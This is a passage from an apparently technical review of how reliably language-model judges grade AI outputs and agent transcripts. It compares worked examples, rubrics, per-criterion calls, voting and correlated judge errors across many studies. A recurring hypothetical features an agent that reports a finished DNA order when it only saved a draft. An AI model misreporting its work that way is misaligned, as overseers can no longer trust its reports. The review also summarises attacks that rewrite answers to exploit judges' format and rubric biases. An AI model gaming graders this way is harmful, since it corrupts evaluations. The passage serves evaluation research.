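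The edited version differs from one that already used separate calls in only two ways, the examples and the background. With the edited version, GPT-4o's tau with humans was higher on all 13 essay criteria, but Llama's was significantly lower on three of the five criteria for the first essay question. The two judges agreed more with each other on 12 of the 13 criteria. This is the best sign in the study that examples can make judges agree more, although the background may have caused the increase.

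The analytic rubrics for instruction-following did not show this pattern. Adding examples to separate calls changed tau with the experts from 0.464 to 0.471 for GPT-4o and from 0.445 to 0.426 for Llama. Huynh and colleagues offer a plausible reason: the essay examples answered the same question as the essay being graded and used the same rubric, but each instruction had its own list of yes-or-no questions, so the examples showed how to grade different criteria. If that is right, an agent evaluation with many different tasks may need expert-graded examples for each task.

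Examples also mattered less than whether the experts agreed with each other. All three experts gave the same score to about 26% of the instruction-following answers, and on these GPT-4o's tau was 0.792 without examples and 0.803 with them. On the 21% of answers where the experts gave three different scores, its tau was 0.220 without examples and 0.268 with them. Llama gained more from the examples in both groups, but it also did far better where the experts agreed. Part of this gap arises because three different scores on a scale from 1 to 5 always average between 2 and 4, so the disputed answers have a narrower range of average scores and are harder to rank.

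### Score levels and rankings

The main expected benefit of worked examples is that they make judges similarly strict. Kendall's tau is a poor test of this because it ignores a constant difference in strictness between judges. Measures that count the size of the gap between judges' scores are better suited, and some of them show larger effects.

In *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026), a Llama 4 judge graded essays from two other ASAP questions. On one, removing the judge's three examples lowered its weighted kappa with human raters from 0.663 to 0.503. On the other, removing the examples reduced agreement more than replacing the detailed rubric with a generic one, with a kappa of 0.508 compared with 0.561. But the study compares one judge with people, so it can't show whether a second judge's scores would have shifted in the same direction.

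*ELMES+* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared four model judges with 11 human experts on tutoring and lesson planning. The judges clearly differed in strictness but ranked the tested systems in much the same order. GPT-4.1 gave one system's exam questions a perfect average of 5.000, while the experts gave them 4.07. Claude 4 Sonnet was consistently strict.

Giving the judges expert-scored examples and instructions on how to reason reduced the gap between their average scores and the experts' by about 30%. A lenient judge and a strict judge that both move towards the experts will usually also move towards each other, but the 30% figure doesn't measure agreement between judges. It also doesn't separate the effect of the examples from the effect of the instructions. Average scores can match even when a judge and the experts disagree about individual answers.

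Apollo Research's *What makes a good monitoring prompt?* (2026) reports a similar result for agents. Removing the worked example from a judge of coding-agent transcripts shifted score levels slightly but left the ranking unchanged. The study measured this against labels built partly from the same rubric.

One worked example adds little accuracy when only the ranking of answers counts. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) had GPT-5.4 grade answers to 1,753 questions from the benchmark RewardBench 2. Each question had four answers, one of them correct. GPT-5.4 scored every answer from 1 to 10, and it got a question right only if it scored the correct answer higher than the other three. Its accuracy was 71.7% without an example and one to two percentage points higher with one.

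An example from an unrelated category helped as much as a correct answer from the same category, with accuracy at 72.4% in both cases. The example apparently gave the judge a reference point on the scale but no information specific to the task. When the researchers averaged eight scores for each answer, examples barely helped, with accuracy at 81.5% without one and 81.7% with the best kind. A single sentence telling the judge what to focus on helped more, raising accuracy by 3.0 points with one score per answer and by 2.1 points with the average of eight.

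These results probably understate how much a good example can help. Lail and Markham had GPT-5.4 score the example once and then showed it that score. A worked example usually comes with a score that an expert has established as correct, which gives the judge information it didn't already have.

Examples can also make a judge more consistent without making it more accurate. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) tested whether judges choosing the better of two chatbot answers kept to their verdicts when the answers swapped positions. Examples raised the share of cases in which GPT-4 did so from 65.0% to 77.5%, but its agreement with humans stayed about the same. GPT-3.5's consistency rose from 46.2% to 55.0%, but its bias changed direction. The share of cases in which it favoured whichever answer came first fell from 50.0% to 16.2%, while the share in which it favoured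 whichever came second rose from 1.2% to 28.7%. These are old models, and newer ones may react differently.

### Short examples inside the criteria

An evaluator can also put brief examples into the rubric. For instance, a criterion that a report must name a relevant policy might list two or three in brackets. Such a list shows what would meet the criterion but, unlike a worked example, doesn't include a graded answer.

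*RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 101 ordinary research requests. Three commercial agents searched the web and each wrote a long report on every request. Nine experts then graded the 303 reports against 2,593 criteria, marking each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. The researchers used macro-F1 to measure how well the model judges agreed with the experts. For a two-level version, they counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied".

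| Reports by | Scale | No examples | Short examples | Machine-expanded criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Two levels | 0.696 | 0.724 | 0.508 |
| Gemini | Two levels | 0.733 | 0.760 | 0.564 |
| OpenAI | Two levels | 0.709 | 0.721 | 0.528 |
| Perplexity | Three levels | 0.523 | 0.559 | 0.371 |
| Gemini | Three levels | 0.539 | 0.567 | 0.417 |
| OpenAI | Three levels | 0.532 | 0.557 | 0.387 |

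Short examples raised macro-F1 by 1.2 to 2.8 points for two-level grading and by 2.5 to 3.6 points for three-level grading, though the paper's text gives slightly different ranges from its table. These figures match those reported for Gemini 2.5 Pro elsewhere in the paper, so they appear to describe a single judge. We therefore can't tell from them whether examples made the study's three judges agree more. The gains are small but appear for all three agents. If the experts had the examples in front of them when they graded, part of the gains may come from giving the judge the same text.

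Having a language model rewrite the criteria lowered macro-F1 by 19 to 22 points on two levels and by 15 to 19 points on three. These losses were far larger than the gains from the short examples. Sharma and colleagues blame changes in meaning and emphasis. The rewriting added both qualifications and further examples, so the experiment doesn't show which of them caused the drop. But it does show that evaluators shouldn't assume an expert's rubric keeps its meaning after a model elaborates it.

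Agreement was 16 to 22 points higher with the two-level scale than with the three-level one, depending on the judge. The authors conclude that partial credit introduces ambiguity. That is probably true, but the comparison exaggerates the effect. The researchers created the two-level verdicts by merging two labels in the existing ones, without having the judges grade again. A judge that guessed at random among equally common labels would get a macro-F1 of about 0.50 with two labels and 0.33 with three, so some of the increase comes from having fewer labels.

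Merging the labels also hides partial progress. An evaluator who wants to see that progress needs the middle level, and could use worked examples to show where it begins and ends.

### What an official answer can do alone

Lin tested how much a reference answer contributes by removing parts of the rubric for 12 questions from Taiwanese national exams. The study counts GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three reasoning levels, as six judges. They graded the same answers with all three versions of the rubric.

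| Guidance for the judge | ICC between judges |
|---|---|
| Official answer, criteria and score levels | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing the criteria and levels made no measurable difference to the ICC, but it slightly increased the average gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores for an answer, from 0.122 to 0.145 of full marks. The ICC stayed level because the scores of different answers also moved slightly further apart on the questions where scores varied, which raises the ICC.

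Removing the official answer as well raised scores by 0.074 of full marks and pushed them closer together. Judges could still distinguish good answers from bad when they could work out the solution themselves, as with a mathematics question. On questions they could check only against the official answer, the spread of scores shrank to about a third of what it had been. More reasoning had made almost no difference when judges had the full rubric, but now it brought their scores closer to those they had given with the full rubric. A reference answer should therefore help most when the judge doesn't know the subject well enough to grade without it.

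Lin measured agreement between judges, and no human examiner graded the answers. The six judges were also only two models run at different settings, and judges from the same model disagreed less with each other than with judges from the other model. Agreement among six different models might depend more on the criteria.

Three of the 12 questions were essays for which the exam board had published no official answer. When Lin removed the criteria from these, the judge saw only the question and the essay. The finding that an official answer is enough is therefore based on the other nine questions. The six model-written essays received almost the same score whether the judges had detailed levels or no guidance. Either the essays were equally good or the judges couldn't tell them apart, and Lin says only human graders could determine which.

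### Transcripts with no single right answer

Some parts of an agent's transcript resemble Lin's short exam answers. In the ordering case, the right part, quantity and address are facts that a judge can compare with a reference answer. Lin's result probably applies to such criteria too, although the judge first has to find the relevant step. A transcript can run to many pages, while the exam answers averaged roughly 230 characters from one model and 520 from the other.

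Other criteria are more like the essays because many different responses can meet them. An agent can respond sensibly to an unexpected error in many ways, and many different written plans can work. A single reference would show only one good response, and Lin's essay scores varied too little to show whether it would help.

Judges also have trouble agreeing on partial success. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tested how judges graded agents' calls to software tools, with and without showing the judges the correct answer. Even when six general-purpose judges had the correct answer, they disagreed mostly over 0.5, the score for partial credit. This is probably because the correct answer shows what full success looks like but not how much credit a partly successful attempt deserves. A worked example with a score of 0.5 would show them.

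The benchmark also included Prometheus 2, a model trained specifically for grading. Its verdicts matched those of the other judges barely more often than chance, with a kappa between 0.01 and 0.07, whether or not it was given the correct answer.

### When a reference answer or rubric misleads the judge

*Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how model judges handle answers written to exploit the grading, which the studies so far did not include. It used 1,056 pairs of answers to 12 kinds of ordinary task, where the better answer in each pair was known. A language model produced a reference answer and a rubric. Another model then rewrote the weaker answer to imitate features of the reference or rubric without changing the answer's meaning. Six models judged the original and altered pairs.

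A reference answer raised all six judges' accuracy by 0.6 to 4.7 percentage points on the original pairs but lowered it by 0.2 to 4.5 points on the altered pairs. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell the most, from 64.3% to 59.8%. Rubrics had smaller effects, changing accuracy by −0.3 to +3.3 points on the original pairs and lowering it by 0.1 to 2.2 points on the altered pairs.

Many of these differences are small, but the reversal for reference answers is consistent. Rewriting the answers lowered accuracy more. Even without a reference, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell from 69.2% on the original pairs to 59.7% on those rewritten to resemble the reference. Some rewrites may have made the weaker answer the better one, in which case a judge would have been right to prefer it.

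A second test used 400 harder samples from mathematics, creative writing and role-play, and targeted one bias at a time. In mathematics, an attack succeeded if the judge found an error in the original solution but not in the altered one. In the other two tasks, it succeeded if the score rose by more than a set amount. The researchers also recorded how often these changes happened without an attack.

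The results support two of the worries about examples. When a flawed mathematical solution copied the style of the reference, GPT-4o-mini missed the error in 55% of cases, compared with 8% without an attack. Li and colleagues call this format bias. They also describe solution fixation bias, a preference for answers that follow the reference's approach even when it is unsuitable. In creative writing, attacks that exploited this bias raised DeepSeek-R1's scores in 53% of cases, compared with 8% without an attack. The experiment used reference answers, but a worked example also contains a complete answer, so it could bias a judge in the same way.

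Rubrics can also lead a judge to overlook faults they don't mention, or to let its impression on one criterion affect its scores on the others. In creative writing, attacks based on these two weaknesses succeeded against Qwen2.5-32B in 27% and 29% of cases, compared with 15% without an attack. In role-play, where the rubric deducts points for specific faults, the figures were 14% and 17%, with the same 15% baseline. More precise rules seem to have protected this judge. They protected QwQ-32B, a model built to reason at length, much less, and the role-play attacks on it succeeded in 30% and 28% of cases, again with a 15% baseline.

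A long rubric can also contain more criteria than a judge can apply at once. The researchers gave judges role-play dialogues with 20 separate faults, each tied to its own criterion. When the judges checked all the criteria together, they found no more than about 15 faults. Checking one dimension at a time removed this limit, but the judges then reported one or two faults even in dialogues that had none.

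## Does grading step by step make scores more reliable?

Judges found more faults in long dialogues when they checked one dimension at a time. But "stepwise grading" also refers to other procedures, which differ so much that a good result for one is weak evidence for another. When RAND compared judges with experts, a judge that read the whole rubric and gave one score usually did best. On a newer benchmark with much longer coding transcripts, checking each criterion separately did better.

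### Five procedures that share a name

| Procedure | What the judge does in the DNA-ordering case |
|---|---|
| Reasoning before scoring | Describes how the order went, then gives a total from 0 to 6 |
| One criterion at a time | Decides criteria 1 to 6 in order, within one response |
| A separate call for each criterion | Reads the transcript six times, each time with a single criterion, and a program adds up the verdicts |
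| Weighted subcriteria | Scores parts such as "accuracy of the order" and "completion", and a program multiplies each by a weight and adds them |
| Turn by turn | Updates a running record after each of the agent's actions, and takes the final score from that record |

That transcript is hard to grade because the agent saved a draft but reported a finished order. Reasoning before scoring helps if it makes the judge look up the page's last reply, but the judge can also reason fluently from the agent's closing message. Grading the criteria one by one in a single response makes the judge consider criterion 6 separately, but its five earlier verdicts are still in its context and may influence the sixth. Using a separate call for each criterion removes that influence but costs more, and the judge can't use what it notices while checking the address when it checks the confirmation.

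Weighted subcriteria can hide the failure. If "accuracy" has a weight of 0.7 and "completion" 0.3, an agent that fills in the form perfectly but never places the order still gets 70%. A judge that grades turn by turn might record the order as placed when the agent clicks the button, then not correct this when the page shows that the order is still a draft.

Evaluators often combine these procedures, so it is hard to tell how much each one helps. Huynh and colleagues' essay study, for example, combined separate calls with worked examples and extra background. The effect of written reasoning is the hardest to isolate because it accompanies most of the other procedures. The closest evidence is from Lin's exam study, where more reasoning made almost no difference once judges had the full rubric.

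### RAND's comparison of five methods

Dev and colleagues compared five ways of setting up a judge. With a single rubric, the judge receives the whole rubric in one call and returns one score. With a list of items, the judge scores each item 0 or 1 in a separate call, and the results are added. In criteria decomposition, the model o4-mini splits the rubric into weighted subcriteria. In metaprompting, a model writes a longer version of the rubric that includes an expert persona, decision rules and examples. The fifth method uses DSPy, software that tries different instructions and worked examples and keeps those with the lowest error on a practice set.

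Four of the five judges were OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini version of each), and the fifth was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. RAND left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, because they cost more, take longer and often don't allow a temperature of zero. The study therefore can't show how a reasoning model would respond to any of the five methods.

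Each judge graded four sets of answers:

- 235 school essays, which two or three trained raters had scored from 1 to 6.
- 596 chatbot responses from HarmBench, a public test of whether models comply with harmful requests. Three people had marked each response yes or no, which gives a score from 0 to 3.
- 48 answers to biology questions, written by the small model Mistral-7B. Three biologists with doctorates had graded them against lists of 1 to 22 items.
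- The 70 DNA-ordering transcripts of TwistDNA, each graded from 0 to 6 by a single biologist.

RAND measured each judge's mean absolute error against these human grades and divided it by the width of the scale. On the DNA-ordering scale, an error of 0.1 therefore equals 0.6 of a point. The table gives the errors of the strongest and weakest judge on the biology answers. "Split rubric" means weighted subcriteria for the essays and HarmBench, and separate items for the other two sets.

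| Answers | Judge | Single rubric | Split rubric | Metaprompting | DSPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | GPT-4.1 | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| Essays | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.136 | 0.180 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| HarmBench | GPT-4.1 | 0.098 | 0.235 | 0.436 | 0.469 |
| HarmBench | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.133 | 0.387 | 0.437 | 0.153 |
| Biology | GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.129 | 0.122 |
| Biology | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 | 0.258 | 0.251 |
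| DNA orders | GPT-4.1 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.133 | 0.188 |
| DNA orders | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.060 | 0.081 | 0.052 | 0.188 |

Weighted subcriteria raised the error of all five judges on both sets where RAND tried them, and raised it most on HarmBench. A likely reason is that HarmBench's rubric disqualifies a response outright for certain faults, such as being vague or very short. Under a weighted sum, a response that fails one part still gets points for the others.

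For the essays, splitting the rubric also changed the grading criteria. The split rubric gave 49% of the weight to structure and coherence and only 8% to language and mechanics. It also rewarded evidence "from source texts". The original rubric never mentions such evidence, and RAND told its nonexpert graders that the essays didn't need it. RAND had people review the split rubrics, and they made no changes.

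All five judges also did worse on the DNA-ordering transcripts when they graded item by item. GPT-4.1's error was 0.038 with a single rubric, or 16 points over the 70 transcripts, and 0.086 with separate items, or 36 points. The uncertainty ranges overlap slightly (0.019 to 0.060 and 0.048 to 0.126), and RAND didn't test the two methods against each other. With only one biologist per transcript, some of the difference may reflect that biologist's habits. The rubric is private, so outsiders can't check whether its items depend on each other, which would make them hard to grade separately.

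The biology answers are the exception. Grading each item separately reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 0.263 to 0.155, and reduced the errors of GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini by less. The two larger judges, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, got slightly worse. Only Haiku's change is large compared with its uncertainty. Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models have difficulty applying many criteria in one call. They also found that item-by-item grading had lower error on longer lists, but this is partly because one wrong verdict is an error of 100% on a list with one item and 5% on a list with 20.

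RAND's summary attributes a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points to the single rubric, but that figure comes from a comparison with weaker judge models, Prometheus and GPT-4.1 nano, which also used a single rubric. It therefore measures the benefit of a better model. The evidence for the simpler procedure is the comparison of procedures within each judge, shown in the table.

The significance tests are also stricter than necessary. RAND appears to correct twice for running 20 tests, once in the p-values and again in the threshold. With only one correction, GPT-4o grading item by item would also have significantly outperformed GPT-4.1 nano on the DNA-ordering transcripts.

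A smaller part of the study compared GPT-4.1 with non-experts, three grading the essays and three grading the biology answers. After adjusting for differences between graders, GPT-4.1's error with a single rubric was 3 percentage points lower than theirs on the essays and 1.5 points lower on the biology answers, though the biology difference was not statistically significant. Dev and colleagues recommend the single rubric as the default, with grading items separately as an option for small models or long lists. That advice is reasonable for judges like the five they tested.

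### Why the optimised prompts did badly

DSPy uses graded answers to tune a judge, and expert grades are scarce. RAND therefore had GPT-4.1 write answers meant to earn a given score and had o4-mini grade them. It kept an answer only if o4-mini's score matched the intended one, and an expert then looked through the set for wrong labels. Requiring the scores to match tends to remove borderline answers, which are the most useful for tuning a judge. RAND also discarded answers that were too similar to others, but for the DNA-ordering transcripts it set the similarity limit at 0.9999, which lets near copies through.

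Dev and colleagues suspect that the prompts overfit the synthetic essays and so failed on real ones. Their results for weighted subcriteria support this, because RAND tuned those weights on synthetic essays too. With two criteria of three subcriteria each, GPT-4.1 mini's error was 0.090 on the synthetic essays and 0.142 on the real ones.

Overfitting isn't the only problem, because at least one optimised prompt contained a mistake. The essay prompt that RAND prints limits scores to a range of 1 to 4, although the scale runs from 1 to 6. All four of its worked examples have a score of 3 or 4, and it doesn't allow any commentary, so the judge can't write out its reasons before scoring. GPT-4o's error on the essays rose from 0.119 with the single rubric to 0.333 with DSPy.

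Something similar probably happened with the DNA orders, where four different judges had the same error, 0.188, and test statistics that matched to four decimal places. This would be unlikely unless all four gave practically the same scores, perhaps one fixed score for every transcript. Reading the prompt and a few dozen grades would have exposed both problems. These problems are not evidence against tuning a prompt on real answers that experts have graded.

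### Long coding transcripts favour separate calls

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 models as judges of AI agents' work. Their benchmark has 2,458 criteria, each paired with a research report or a coding transcript, and the judge decides whether the criterion is met. The reports average about 7,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and the transcripts about 49,000. Two groups of people labelled every criterion independently and agreed on 90.4% (kappa 0.808). The researchers settled the rest by going back to the evidence.

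The benchmark scores judges by balanced accuracy, which is the average of two percentages: the met criteria that the judge marks as met, and the unmet criteria that it marks as unmet. Guessing scores 50. The researchers calculate balanced accuracy for each of four categories of criteria and average the results. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on the reports, with 94.7, and GPT-5.4 scored highest on the coding transcripts, with 89.4. Measured against the final labels, the human groups averaged 94.5 on the reports and 90.5 on the transcripts, so the best judges were about as accurate as one careful group of annotators.

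Peng and colleagues tested grading procedures on a fifth of the criteria with six of the judges, all reasoning models. Putting several criteria into one call made little difference on the research reports, but it made the judges perform much worse on the coding transcripts. Kimi K2.6 lost 20 points with two criteria per call and 31 with four, and GLM-5.1 lost 5 and 23. Every judge did worse with four or five criteria per call than with one. Peng and colleagues explain that evidence in a coding transcript is scattered among tool calls, failed attempts and repairs, so the judge has to search the same long text for several things at once.

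The exact sizes of these losses are not very reliable. Only 17% of the coding criteria are unmet, so the subset has about 29 unmet ones. If they are spread evenly, the smallest category has about three, and changing the verdict on one of those moves the overall score by about four points. The direction is much more certain, because the losses are large and occur with every judge.

### Stricter wording and repeated votes

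Peng and colleagues also tested two variations of the prompt. In the strict version, they instructed the judge to accept a criterion only if the output met it explicitly and completely, and in the flexible version, to accept equivalent wording. On the coding transcripts, the strict version raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 8.5 but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. The flexible version lowered the scores of five of the six judges.

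The differences could arise because each judge errs in its own way. The researchers read the leading judges' errors and found that GPT-5.4 was strict on coding transcripts and often treated optional conditions as requirements, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were more lenient and sometimes overlooked missing steps. A strict prompt may therefore bring one judge closer to the human labels and move another further away, so an evaluator who changes the judge has to test the prompt again.

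Repeating the same judgment and taking the majority verdict helped a little. On the coding transcripts, all six judges improved by 0.4 to 3.3 points with three votes, and most of the gain came within the first five votes. On the research reports, no judge gained more than 1.2 points.

The paper explains the limit with a short formula. If a judge gives the right verdict on a criterion with probability p, a majority of k votes (k being odd) is right with probability

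P = Σ C(k, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(k − j), summed over every j from (k + 1)/2 to k

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the k votes. If p is 0.8, three votes are right 90% of the time and five votes 94%. If p is 0.4, three votes are right only 35% of the time and five votes 32%. In the ordering case, suppose a judge believes the agent's closing message in six runs out of ten. Each extra pair of votes then makes it more certain to award criterion 6 by mistake.

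Voting had both effects on GPT-OSS-120B. On about 80% of the coding criteria, the model was right in most of nine runs, and voting brought its accuracy close to perfect. On the other 20%, its accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to 4.4% with five. Its overall score rose slightly with three votes but ended 3.6 points lower with nine.

### Fixed rubrics and quoted evidence

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a three-stage procedure, RULERS, to tie the judge more closely to the rubric and the text. First, a model turns the rubric into a checklist, typically of 20 items, which stays the same for every answer. The judge then marks each item 0, 1 or 2 and supplies word-for-word quotations, and a program checks that each quotation appears in the answer. Finally, a statistical model learns from answers that people have scored, 200 in the main experiments,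 how to convert the judge's marks into scores on the human scale.

The RULERS paper tested its procedure on two sets of essays, a set of summaries, and a set of short texts generated from data, with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Llama 3.1 models as judges. It measured agreement with human scores using quadratic weighted kappa. RULERS did better than four other procedures in most combinations of judge and task, though not with the Llama judges on summaries.

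Those four procedures didn't use the 200 human scores, so the authors also added the last stage to the simplest of them, a judge that reads the rubric and returns one score. The figures are for GPT-4o mini.

| Task | One direct score | Direct score, converted | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 0.458 | 0.541 | 0.708 |
| Essays by learners of English | 0.240 | 0.345 | 0.529 |
| Summaries | 0.328 | 0.366 | 0.398 |
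| Texts from data | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.614 |

The conversion alone, which involves no stepwise grading, accounts for between a third and just over half of the total gain. The checklist and quotations can't account for all of the rest, because RULERS also gives the statistical model more to work with. The model receives several marks for each answer and can learn from people how to weigh them, whereas a direct judge gives it only one number.

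In a further test, removing only the fixed checklist lowered kappa by 0.02 to 0.07, and removing only the quotations lowered it by 0.02 to 0.05. Kappa fell on all four tasks in both cases, but most of the drops were about the size of their standard errors. RULERS also stayed fairly steady when Hong and colleagues reordered and reworded the rubrics, which is useful if several teams word the same standard differently. It doesn't help if the original rubric is vague, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge, because the judge then applies the same doubtful interpretation to every answer.

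The quotation check has a gap when applied to agents. In the ordering case, a judge could cite the agent's statement "I have placed the order" for criterion 6 and pass the check, because the statement does appear in the transcript. The evaluator would also need to require that evidence of a confirmation come from the ordering page. Hong and colleagues did not test agent transcripts, so it is unknown how well this rule would work.

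Converting scores is riskier in dangerous-capability evaluation than in essay grading. Under the paper's formula, a converted score can't exceed the highest human score among the answers used for the conversion. If those answers all came from weaker systems that earned 4 or less, a new system could do everything right and still get a 4. The method also needs more expert grades than evaluators may have. The UK institute's expert check on a new system usually covers 50 answers per question set. With 50 human-scored summaries instead of 200, RULERS reached 0.281, below the 0.362 of the converted direct score, although it kept its lead on the essays.

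### Grading turn by turn

In *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, Challen and Zilles (2026) describe a written exam in the form of a chat, which they tried in a university AI course with 11 students. One model interviewed the student. A second, hidden model updated its verdict on each criterion after every message, told the interviewer what to ask next, and based the final grade on its running record. The four grades ranged from excellent to unsatisfactory. Students earned full credit only for points they raised without detailed prompting.

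After the course, Claude Fable 5 graded the finished transcripts against the same rules. Its grades matched the original ones exactly in 35% of 40 cases and were within one level in 80%. Claude gave the top grade twice, compared with 20 times for the original grader.

Both the model and the procedure had changed, so Challen and Zilles separated their effects by having GPT-5.2, which had produced the original grades, read the whole transcripts too. Like Claude, it matched the original grades only about a third of the time, but it matched Claude's grades in 65% of cases and was within one level of them in 39 of 40. The gap therefore came from the procedure. The turn-by-turn grader seems to have given students credit for points that the interviewer's detailed questions had prompted.

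A test with a simulated student confirmed the fault. The student knew everything but volunteered nothing and revealed only one fact per question, so it should have earned the second-highest grade at most. The turn-by-turn grader gave it the highest grade. A second reading of the whole transcript resulted in the third-highest.

The experiment does not entirely isolate the effect of turn-by-turn grading, because the original grader also had to steer the conversation while the later ones only had to grade. It also can't show which grades were right, because the two authors graded ten of the transcripts and agreed exactly on only six. The turn-by-turn grades fell at the lenient end of the range between the two authors' grades. On one transcript the authors were two levels apart, partly because one averaged the parts of the exam and the other went by the weakest part. Applying one rule to both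 sets of grades halved their disagreement, which suggests that a rubric should specify how to combine its parts before anyone tests a more elaborate procedure.

Challen and Zilles plan to use the running record to steer the conversation and to base the official grade on the whole transcript. The same division would suit agent evaluations. A running record can show an evaluator where an agent got stuck, and a judge that reads the whole transcript can identify which early successes the agent later undid and which errors it repaired.

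### How small disagreements add up

Splitting a rubric into separate criteria gives judges more verdicts to disagree on. If two judges grade ten criteria and agree on each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, they will agree on all ten for about 60% of transcripts (0.95^10) and disagree on at least one criterion for the other 40%.

Whether that matters depends on how the evaluator combines the verdicts. Suppose an agent passes only if it meets all ten criteria, and two judges make mistakes independently and equally often. If they agree on 95% of the individual verdicts, each judge is wrong on about 2.6% of them. When an agent has met all ten criteria, each judge passes it 77% of the time, and the two judges reach opposite conclusions 35% of the time. When the agent has failed one criterion, they disagree on the overall result only about 4% of the time, and when it has failed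 several, almost never. An all-or-nothing rule is therefore least stable for agents that succeeded, which are the ones a dangerous-capability evaluation must not miss.

Summing the criteria makes the score much less sensitive to disagreements between judges. The same two judges disagree on an average of half a criterion per transcript, so their totals differ on average by at most half a point out of ten. In at least 91% of cases, the totals are equal or differ by one point. A pass mark makes the result unstable again, but only for scores close to it. In the ordering case, where the right score is 4 and the pass mark is 5, two such judges would disagree about 9% of the time on whether the agent passed.

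In practice, disagreements tend to cluster in the same transcripts, which makes complete agreement on a transcript more common and the remaining disagreements larger. In the extreme case, two judges with 95% agreement per criterion could agree on every criterion in 95% of transcripts and on none in the other 5%, where their totals could differ by as much as ten points.

Different judges also make some of the same mistakes. Peng and colleagues found that the errors of three leading judges overlapped by 16% on research reports and 21% on coding transcripts. They call this surprisingly low, and a second judge can catch many of the first one's errors. But two judges that each erred independently on 10% of criteria would share only about 5% of the errors made by either. The 2.6% error rate is therefore optimistic, because two judges that agree 95% of the time can also share errors that their agreement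 doesn't reveal.

### When the extra steps are worth it

Separate calls made judges worse on RAND's DNA-ordering transcripts but better on Peng and colleagues' coding transcripts, even though RAND's could also run to tens of thousands of tokens. The choice of criteria may explain part of the difference. Peng and colleagues removed any criterion that was ambiguous or combined several independent conditions, so each remaining one made sense by itself. They also checked every verdict, while RAND compared totals, in which a point wrongly given and a point wrongly withheld cancel out. A judge that grades all the criteria together can therefore get the total right despite wrong verdicts. RAND's judges were also older models without extended reasoning, so the two results may not conflict.

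Grading each criterion in a separate call seems most useful when the criteria are clear and independent, the evidence is scattered through a long transcript, and the evaluator needs to know which criteria the agent met. It also suits a small model that has many criteria to check. If the answer is short and only the total matters, giving a capable judge the whole rubric at once is cheaper and probably at least as accurate.

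Weighted subcriteria make sense only where strength in one part compensates for weakness in another, and where experts have graded enough real answers to set the weights. An agent's order for DNA doesn't meet the first condition, because filling in the form accurately doesn't make up for an order that never went through. Six separate calls would fit that case better, if each one includes the whole transcript and the judge must quote the ordering page. Even then, the evaluator should also run the plain single-rubric judge on the same expert-graded transcripts, because in RAND's test the more elaborate procedure more than doubled GPT-4.1's error.

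## Can judges agree and still be wrong?

When two model judges give a transcript the same score, an evaluator can't tell from their agreement whether they are right or have made the same mistake. To find out, the evaluator has to compare the score with one known to be correct, and experts don't always agree on the correct score.

### How agreement can rise while accuracy falls

Suppose three judges each answer a yes/no question correctly 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Any two of them agree 82% of the time, because both are right 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both are wrong 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). The majority is right 97.2% of the time, because all three are right 72.9% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) and exactly two are right 24.3% of the time (3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1).

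Now suppose the three judges make identical errors. They always agree, but their majority is right only 90% of the time, which is no better than one judge alone and worse than the panel whose judges sometimes disagree.

Most real panels fall somewhere in between. If each judge has an error rate e, and the correlation between two judges' errors is r (0 for independent errors, 1 for identical ones), then

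agreement = 1 − 2e(1 − e)(1 − r)

If two judges are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, they agree 92% of the time. Two judges with independent errors would agree just as often if each were wrong about 4% of the time. The same agreement rate can therefore occur with error rates that differ by more than a factor of two.

### Judges from different developers share errors

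The correlation of 0.56 comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better answer in 400 pairs from RewardBench 2, where the better answer is known. The three judges were right 92% of the time on average. If their errors had been independent, their majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time, but it was right 93.3% of the time.

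Hossain and colleagues convert the correlation into an effective number of judges, using the rule of thumb for several verdicts on one transcript. For these three judges, the effective number is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. If all three pass a transcript, the evaluator has little more evidence than a single judge's pass would provide.

Choosing leading models from different companies did not make their errors less correlated. The average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different developers and 0.40 between three Gemini models. Between a leading model and a small open-weight one, it was only 0.07, but adding less correlated judges helps only if they are accurate enough. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the small models were right only 66% of the time, and the majority of all eleven was right 91.5%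 of the time, less often than the majority of the original three. On a second set of pairs, about safety, the majority of the eleven was right more often than that of the three (71.3% against 68.0%).

Counting each judge's vote as separate evidence can also exaggerate the evidence for a difference between two systems. On one category of questions, a test that counted the votes of ten small judges separately found a significant difference in 79% of samples of 100 pairs, compared with 52% for a test that counted each pair once.

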